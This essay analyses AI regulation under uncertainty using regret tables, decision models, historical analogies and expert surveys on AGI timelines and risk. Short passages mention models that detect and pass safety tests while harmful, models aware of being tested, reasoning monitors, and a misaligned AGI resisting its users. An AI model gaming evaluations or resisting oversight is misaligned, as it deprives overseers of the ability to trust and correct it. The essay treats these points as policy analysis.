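Governments have to choose their AI rules before they know whether scaling will produce AGI or whether AGI would be harmful. Decision theory can show which beliefs would justify a given rule, though it can't remove the risk of regret. Past technologies show how much harm can come from regulating too much or too little.

### The regret table

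Suppose a government can either impose a strict rule on AI developers or do nothing. The table shows what it would gain or lose by regulating, compared with doing nothing, and the regret from each choice. The numbers are illustrative and the units are arbitrary.

| | No AGI | Benign AGI | Harmful AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from regulating | −1 | −20 | +100 |
| Regret after regulating | 1 | 20 | 0 |
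| Regret after not regulating | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The 1 stands for paperwork and a few lost products, the 20 for delays in getting medicines and cheap expert help, and the 100 for harm averted.

Let p be the probability that scaling produces AGI, and h the probability that AGI, if it comes, is harmful. The expected gain from regulating is

−(1 − p) + p(100h − 20(1 − h))

The part in the large brackets equals 120h − 20, which is positive only if h is more than one in six. Someone who thinks harm is less likely than that should oppose this rule, however sure they are that scaling works. If they put harm at 10%, the rule's expected loss rises with their confidence in scaling, from 1.7 when p is 10% to 7.3 when p is 90%, because the AGI that the rule delays would probably have been benign.

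When h is above one in six, greater confidence in scaling strengthens the case for the rule. If h is 20%, regulating is worthwhile once p exceeds 20%. If h is 30%, p only has to exceed about 6%, so even a firm sceptic about scaling might support the rule.

People who don't trust any of these probabilities could use minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, and choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regret is 20 after regulating and 100 after not regulating, so by this rule the government should regulate whatever the odds.

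Critics reject the method for that reason, since it would favour the rule even if the chance of harm were one in a million and the delay were almost certain to cause deaths. Its ranking of two options can also change when a third is added that nobody would choose. Suppose the government could also fund a crash programme to build AGI, which would do 130 points better than leaving developers alone if AGI is benign and 500 points worse if it is harmful. The largest regret is now 150 for regulating, 130 for leaving developers alone and 600 for the crash programme. Minimax regret therefore now favours leaving developers alone, although nothing about the first two options has changed.

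### When the rule makes things worse

The table assumes that the rule works, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists more than a dozen ways a pause in AI development could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states. An exemption for national security might push AI work into the military, with less public oversight. Box-ticking might crowd out real safety work.

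Bostrom also warns of an overhang, in which chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause and developers make a sudden leap afterward. If each year algorithms became three times as efficient and chips gave 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar, a developer returning after two years could have about 18 times as much effective compute on the same budget.

Rules can also entrench a few firms. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes up 0.1% of a $10 billion annual budget but 20% of a $50 million one. Fewer developers might be easier to supervise, but they would also have more political influence over their regulators.

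To allow for failure, suppose that if AGI is harmful, the rule either works, for a gain of 100, or backfires, for a loss of 40. The last column of the table shows how likely harm must be, given AGI, before regulating can be worthwhile.

| Chance that the rule works | Average gain if AGI is harmful | Harm must be more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 17% |
| 80% | 72 | 22% |
| 50% | 30 | 40% |
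| 30% | 2 | 91% |
| 20% | −12 | never worthwhile |

In the bottom row, people should expect to regret the rule even if AGI is harmful. They might not recognise the mistake, because after a disaster the public could easily conclude that the rules had been too weak. An ineffective rule that does no damage is less serious, but it still uses up money and political support that could have gone to a better rule.

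Unclear rules can do harm even before anyone enforces them. Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. Fewer patents don't necessarily mean worse care, but a decision model should include a loss of that size in the case where AI turns out to be benign.

### How much risk the benefits could justify

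Economists have tried to derive figures like the 20 and the 100 from how people value money and life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a society deciding whether to adopt AI, which would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carry a one-off risk of killing everyone.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, doubling a person's income halves the value of an extra dollar, and at 2 it cuts that value to a quarter. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. The society should accept a risk of up to 35% if the coefficient is close to 1, but no more than 4.9% if it is 2. Even infinite wealth would raise the 4.9% limit only to 7.1%, because at that coefficient there is a ceiling on how much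 good money can do.

Longer lives change the result far more. If AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit at a coefficient of 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%. People would be trading one risk of death against another, so the falling value of extra money wouldn't matter.

Bostrom takes this further. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that launching it kills everyone, launching immediately increases life expectancy as long as

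(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%.

Each of these limits, like the one-in-six threshold, equals the loss from forgoing benign AI divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from avoiding harmful AI. The models can therefore be compared with the regret table.

| Assumptions | Loss if AI is benign, for every 100 gained if it is harmful | Harm must be more likely than |
|---|---|---|
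| Jones, risk aversion of 2, lives no longer | 5 | 4.9% |
| Regret table | 20 | 17% |
| Jones, risk aversion of 2, death rate halved | 41 | 29% |
| Jones, risk aversion near 1, lives no longer | 54 | 35% |
| Bostrom, 1,400 years instead of 40 | 3,400 | 97% |

Jones and Bostrom compare adopting AI with giving it up altogether, which would sacrifice much more than a rule that delays it. Even so, people who agree completely about the risk could disagree about policy because they value long lives and wealth differently, and better evidence about scaling would not settle that disagreement.

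Bostrom's result also depends on counting only the people alive now. Someone who cares whether humanity continues will accept much less risk for the same benefit. Bostrom deliberately sets aside the interests of future generations and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

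In Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With infinite wealth and a coefficient of 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, discounting less raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. Many people would find 91% absurd. Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people consider extinction worse.

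### How long to wait and how fast to adopt

A government can also slow AI down, so Bostrom calculates how long it would be worth waiting for safety research to reduce the risk. In the simplest version, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual death rate is m₀ (1 in 40) before the launch and m₁ (1 in 1,400) after it. If the formula gives a negative number, waiting isn't worthwhile.

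| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

When safety work makes almost no progress, waiting barely lowers the risk, and people die in the meantime. When progress is very fast, a short delay is enough. The longest delays are justified when progress is between these extremes. The table also shows that Bostrom's argument doesn't always favor speed, since a 50% risk falling by a tenth each year would justify waiting more than nine years.

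He then lets the rate of progress vary. Researchers are likely to learn the most about safety once they have an AGI-capable system to study, so in many of his scenarios it is best to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before wide use. Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But companies would be under the most pressure to skip the pause at that stage. A system could also be dangerous before it leaves the laboratory.

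In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), accepting a risk of a few percent can be rational for humanity, but selfish actors in competition accept more. Suppose a company will launch once the risk to itself is below 30%. A new safety technique that cuts the risk from 40% to 25% would lead the company to launch at once instead of waiting. Better safety research can therefore increase the risk in the short run unless someone also restrains the launch.

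In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a gentler kind of restraint, gradual adoption. In their model, each industry can switch to a new technology that may later prove disastrous, and some industries can't switch back. The longer the technology goes without a disaster, the safer it looks. Suppose it has a 20% chance of being disastrous and that, if it is, the disaster strikes at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming has fallen to about 8%. Society should therefore start with the industries where a mistake would do the least damage and add the others later.

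In their model, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly if the damage it can do grows with its abilities, because a short delay sacrifices little of the enormous future benefit, while a mistake becomes more destructive. Companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Social media platforms, for instance, could profit from AI-written disinformation that harms democracy. Separate taxes for each industry could correct this. If governments can't set such taxes, banning the technology in the riskiest industries until the danger has fallen would still help.

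This is a good argument for stricter rules in, say, power grids than in advertising. It applies less well to AGI, because years without a disaster from weak systems are little evidence that much stronger ones are safe. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same speed however widely they use the technology.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both by waiting and by scaling up. They consider a regulator that knows less than the developer and can't be sure what the developer wants. The regulator can secure the best worst-case outcome by capping how far the developer may scale in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. It sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the project itself. A developer that stays below the cap probably has private bad news, and by slowing down it helps everyone else too.

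The speed limit is also the only one of the rules with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. But the proof assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and fully enforce the cap. It also covers only a single developer with no rivals in another country.

### Whether anyone should trust the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because no past event resembles such a catastrophe closely enough. The law professor Matthew Tokson replied on the legal site Lawfare in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He quotes their principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", and thinks this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. Governments have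 acted on climate change and pandemics without precise probabilities.

Tokson also thinks people can estimate the risk piece by piece. Earlier progress in AI helps them estimate how capable systems will become, and known cases of misbehaviour help them estimate whether those systems will follow human aims. Species that humans have driven to extinction suggest what could follow. He recommends making the decision by maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

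He is right that uncertainty does not justify doing nothing, because a government that does nothing is also betting on a probability. His positive proposals are weaker. Multiplying rough estimates also multiplies their errors, so three estimates that could each be wrong by a factor of three can give an answer wrong by a factor of 27. Maximin ignores probabilities just as minimax regret does, and its answer depends on which worst case one imagines. Someone who thinks enforcing a worldwide ban could lead to permanent tyranny can use maximin to argue against the ban.

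Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against rules that would sacrifice a lot if AGI is benign. Carlsmith's estimates ran from about 1% to 40% under different assumptions. The threshold of one in six lies inside that range, so such estimates can't settle the case for the strict rule in the table. A milder rule might lose only 0.1 if AGI is benign and avert a tenth of the harm if it is harmful, for a gain of 10. That rule can be worthwhile if the probability of harm is above about 1%. Governments can therefore justify precautions with small downsides without agreeing on how likely harm is.

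Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because conclusive evidence may appear only when the damage occurs. But rules made early may address the wrong danger. Policy researchers call this the evidence dilemma. Requiring developers to report serious incidents and test results eases it somewhat, because outsiders would otherwise see little of the evidence.

### Nuclear power, leaded petrol and recombinant DNA

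The rules on American nuclear power are the standard example of regulation regretted as too strict. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission forecast that reactors would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. No reactor whose construction began from 1979 through 2012 was completed. Safety requirements kept growing, especially after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and builders sometimes had to redo finished work to meet them. High interest rates and slow growth in demand for electricity also discouraged utilities, so regulation is only partly to blame.

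Coal supplied much of the electricity instead, including about half of the total in 2000. *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* (Henneman et al., 2023) attributes 460,000 deaths between 1999 and 2020 to fine particles from coal plants. If nuclear power had met the 1973 forecast and replaced only coal, it would have displaced about two-thirds of the coal power in 2000. That is an upper limit, but even a small share of the 460,000 deaths would far exceed any harm from American reactor accidents. The rest of the economy still grew, so strict rules on one technology did not lead to general stagnation.

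Governments acted much too late on leaded petrol. In 1924 several workers died while making tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines from knocking. The producers suspended sales the next year while a federal committee investigated, then resumed them after it found no good grounds for a ban. For the next four decades, industry-funded scientists did most of the research and insisted that critics prove harm before anyone restricted the product.

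The 1925 pause in leaded petrol sales achieved little because nobody used it to start independent monitoring. The United States began reducing lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits of a tighter limit would be roughly ten times the cost. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to leaded petrol, an average of 2.6 each.

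Restrictions on recombinant DNA research went better. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because they feared the work might create new diseases. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as the danger came to look smaller.

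The delay hindered some research. A Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in England. A rival team working with Genentech used synthetic DNA, which the guidelines treated less strictly, and produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978. The insulin went on sale in 1982. No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA, though we can't tell how much of that is due to the precautions.

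The Asilomar rules did little harm partly because biologists could study the hazard in small experiments and then loosen the rules. Reactor rules mostly got tighter, and the evidence on lead came from companies that wanted to sell it. This suggests that people are less likely to regret a rule if independent researchers collect the evidence and regulators can tighten or loosen the rule. The comparison with AI is limited because the National Institutes of Health could enforce its guidelines through research grants, whereas AI companies have private investors and strong rivals. A misaligned AGI might also resist its users, which none of the three earlier technologies could do.

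### AI laws, pauses and promises

In 2024, California's legislature passed a fairly strict AI bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. Tokson called the bill a small step in the right direction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost even if they weren't used for anything risky.

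In 2025 he signed SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Mondaq, also focuses on safety plans and incident reports. In the regret table, these laws impose little burden if AGI is benign and directly prevent little harm, but they produce evidence. The break-ins of 2026 don't show whether people should regret the veto of SB 1047, since the bill might not have changed how OpenAI ran its tests.

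The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the European Union has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. The duties will now apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring, a delay of 16 months, and from August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, a delay of 12 months. The postponement has limited importance for AGI because the EU's separate duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

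Companies have also restrained themselves. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The latest estimate is that METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so two weeks is about an eighth of a doubling. In September OpenAI stopped most work in which its most capable models used tools, and it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused some riskier training.

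These pauses caused small losses compared with the 20 points in the table, and OpenAI's did not become the permanent ban that Bostrom worries about, since the company introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But the companies chose when to stop and when to restart. In February Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The promise was most needed in that case, because a company without a lead has the strongest commercial reason to take risks.

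On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Little would be lost if AGI proved benign, but if it proved harmful, people might regret having relied on the accord instead of passing a law, unless the auditors could stop a release.

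### Rules that wait for evidence

An if-then commitment binds a developer only when stated evidence appears. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until it has put specified safeguards in place. Such a rule can be worthwhile even when applying the same restriction to everyone would be a mistake.

Return to the regret table and suppose that AGI has a 10% chance of being harmful. Regulating every AGI would then gain 100 in one case out of ten and lose 20 in the other nine, for an average loss of 8. Now suppose that a test raises an alarm for 80% of harmful systems and 10% of benign ones, and that the rule applies only after an alarm. The average result is

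(0.1 × 0.8 × 100) − (0.9 × 0.1 × 20) = 6.2

The same restriction now brings a gain because it no longer applies to most benign systems. The rule is worthwhile as long as the test catches more than 18% of harmful systems. If harmful systems detected the test and it caught only 8% of them, the rule would bring an average loss of 1. The case for such rules therefore depends on how well the tests work on models that may change their behaviour to pass them.

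In one of Bostrom's models, a system is tested repeatedly, and its chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. If that risk stays the same, a system with a 50% risk has a 3% chance of passing five tests in a row, while a system with a 5% risk has a 77% chance. The tests are much worse at separating moderate risks, since the chance is 59% at a 10% risk and 33% at a 20% risk. Bostrom still finds that deciding when to launch based on test results is better than setting a fixed date, provided that the people in charge act on the results.

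Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed a commitment of this kind, a series of limits on pretraining loss. Developers would agree on a first limit, measured by loss together with other indicators, and would not exceed it until they reached a stated safety milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors of models' written reasoning. Then they would set the next limit. He expects current auditing methods to become less reliable as loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, and models to become more aware of being tested. He also thinks pretraining could advance very rapidly as soon as 2027, and that safety research probably won't keep up.

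The proposal resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, because its cap also moves when new evidence arrives. It has an advantage over limits on training compute, such as the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer can match a 10^26-operation model with about 10^25 operations two years later and fall below the threshold. A limit on loss would still apply, because better algorithms lower the loss too.

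But developers could evade a loss limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure, or by training on less code, which would worsen their score on OpenAI's test but do little harm to other abilities. Hindustan Times also points out that scores may be hard to compare across companies. An error of 0.05 would equal almost four months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate, enough to change whether a new model is allowed to go ahead. Independent testers would need a secret set of varied texts, and the agreement would need a second limit based on what finished models can do.

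The milestone is an even harder problem. If each company decides whether its own monitor is good enough, commercial pressure will make the limit easy to pass. If outsiders decide and nobody builds a good enough monitor, a temporary limit could become a permanent ban. Developers could reduce both dangers by specifying in advance which hidden misbehaviour a monitor must detect and how often, and by setting a date for independent experts to reconsider the limit.

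Companies would also have to agree to a cap. Hindustan Times asks whether Anthropic, which now has public shareholders, and developers of open models would accept one. If OpenAI alone stopped at 0.70, it would give up its lead while others continued, and it could regret the pause even if AGI turned out to be harmful.

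## Surveys, forecasts and the observations that would settle the question

The decision models use the probabilities that scaling will produce AGI and that AGI would be harmful. Nobody can measure either one, so people ask experts. Their answers differ by decades on timing and enormously on risk, partly because the experts answered different questions.

### Whether researchers think scaling is enough

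The most quoted survey comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an academic society. For its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) asked researchers whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% called this unlikely or very unlikely. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* points out that 67% of the 475 respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies.

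The survey question is closest to the narrow reading of the scaling hypothesis, so a researcher who expects steady improvements in method to lead to AGI could still have answered "unlikely". The survey report also predates GPT-5 and Astra, since it came out in March 2025.

In a smaller, more recent poll, Cybernews asked 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026 what AGI would take. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. The result looks less sceptical than AAAI's, but the questions differ, and with 103 people the margin of error would be about ten points even in a random sample.

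Two-thirds of the respondents to the Cybernews survey also said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Since more than half thought AGI needed a breakthrough, at least 18% must expect that breakthrough soon. Doubting that scaling is enough therefore doesn't necessarily mean thinking that AGI is far away.

Researchers' views also seem to depend on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of the leading companies. Company staff see unreleased models, but they also have money and careers tied to the technology.

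### When they expect AGI

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when they expect advanced AI to arrive. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% of those invited replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts invited people who had published at academic venues, where those companies publish less than they used to.

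The table compares the main forecasts. Each date is the one by which the respondents thought the event had a 50% chance of happening.

| Who answered | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
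| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | mid-2028 |

The dates in the first two rows should be close together, because a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person can presumably do every job. Yet they are 56 years apart, and the researchers who ran the survey couldn't fully explain the gap. The forecast depends heavily on which question is asked, and quoting only one of the dates hides this.

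The date for tasks has also moved, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. Forecasters who expect to keep moving a date earlier should move it now. Three revisions in the same direction suggest that researchers adjusted too slowly, though most of the change came in one revision, after ChatGPT's release.

The third row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which counts a commercial system as AGI if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 50% chance by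 2050. Multiplying these figures by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. Superforecasters gave similar answers, with a 50% chance by 2047 under the same condition.

Forecasters on the public site Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts there have moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even for a definition that includes robotics.

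The shortest forecast in the table is for something narrower than AGI. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027". The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group explained a simple way to calculate the date in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If AI makes programmers U times as fast, the method assumes that U − 1 doubles at regular intervals. The number of months left is

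d × log₂[(U at the milestone − 1)/(U now − 1)]

Here d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo thinks U is 2 now and would be about 20 at the milestone, with a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, so counting from August 2026 the milestone would arrive in May 2028. If AI currently speeds programmers up by a factor of only 1.2, the date moves to May 2029. The date therefore depends only modestly on today's speed-up, but heavily on growth continuing at that pace. Part of the evidence for the pace comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may exaggerate.

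The group's forecasts now also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. In October, Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast for AGI. But the 2034 forecast was from January, and the group had shortened its forecasts twice since.

### How likely they think harm is

AI Impacts asks survey respondents for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives this wording and the 2023 results, a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In the latest survey, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

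The doubling of the median is less significant than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers, and when AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more. If a few more people had answered 5%, the median would have been lower, but the mean would hardly have changed.

Who answers a survey affects the result at least as much. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, asked a slightly altered version of the question beforehand, gave an average answer of 50.5%. People who already worry about extinction are more likely to attend such an event.

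The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about more precisely defined events in May and June 2026. Its main question on catastrophe was about AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, set a much lower threshold. It counted more than a million deaths, or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, as catastrophic.

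| Who answered | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 10% |
| Institute's experts, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Institute's experts, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 10% |
| Institute's experts | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | 62% |
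| The 272 experts | Catastrophe from each of 18 separate risks, by 2030 | over 10% |

The last row looks more alarming than the second partly because it includes events that the second leaves out, such as a very expensive cyberattack. Even assuming rapid progress, the institute's median expert gave a 1% chance that more than 10% of humanity would die by 2030.

The institute's experts put the risk five times higher in the rapid scenario, which supports the idea that faster progress brings more danger. But none of its scenarios describes a world in which scaling fails. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a forum post, argues that even the slow scenario, as worded that year, describes something close to AGI by 2030. The 2% estimate may therefore be too high for a world in which AI stalls.

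Insiders' estimates of the risk from AI became news in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% but no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no figure but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

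These estimates come from people who chose to speak out, so their average means little. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026)).

Many experts see a serious risk and still expect AI to do more good than harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, 57.5% of experts predicted a positive overall effect on the United States over 20 years. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers a later round, mentions a possible ten-year rise in life expectancy if progress is rapid.

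### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasters have recently underestimated how quickly AI would improve. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came a year later. In spring 2026, experts surveyed by the same institute expected that by the end of the year a model could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person up to 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

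One outcome can't show that a 60% forecast was bad, but the forecasts that missed have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and that AI experts and he himself also underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they promised in six months typically took six to 18 months.

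AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict Todd. Of the five public predictions it had settled by September, only one came true, which was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Hinton's prediction that radiology would end, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, and Altman's that agents would join the workforce. But the site collects the most prominent predictions, which usually come from optimists with something to sell or publicise. Todd's comparison also covers more cautious people, so both results can be right.

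Kokotajlo has one of the better forecasting records. Williams, who doubts that superintelligence is imminent, says that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. "AI 2027" predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred. The AI Futures Project estimates that progress has run at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, though it is assessing its own forecast.

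In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risks with 169 superforecasters and experts. The median superforecaster gave about a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 12%. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall, so their records give no reason to prefer either estimate.

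### Where the best-known people stand

LeCun and Marcus still think that scaling language models won't lead to human-level AI. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus writes that scaling "would not lead to AGI — and it hasn't". The absence of AGI so far proves little, because scaling is still going on.

Marcus's headline also overstates what Altman said. Altman bet that somebody would find a new architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on the networks before them, but he didn't say that AGI required one. In a separate talk at Stanford he called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided", but conceded that they "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks that need good judgment (The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*). His position is close to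 the broad reading and less confident than his January 2025 claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that developers should push scaling as far as it goes, because it will be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it. But he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary. Marcus nevertheless counts him among those who have given up on scaling.

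Among the early believers in scaling, Sutskever has changed his view the most. He now thinks that current methods will keep improving for a while and then stall, and in late 2025 he expected that a system able to learn as well as a person would arrive in 5 to 20 years. Chollet has moved a little in the other direction. When o3 solved most of his first set of puzzles in December 2024, he called it a "surprising and important step-function increase" in what AI could do. He still thinks AGI needs more than a larger language model.

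Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, could come as early as 2026, though it could also take much longer. That year is nearly over. Models have reached that level in parts of mathematics, but evidence from office work and research design suggests they haven't in most fields.

### What would change their minds

People who bet on AI progress have to say in advance what would prove them wrong. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description and converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000. At those stakes, the bet favors Brundage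 only if his chance of winning is above about 91%. The list also includes writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, so the result may depend on the judges' taste.

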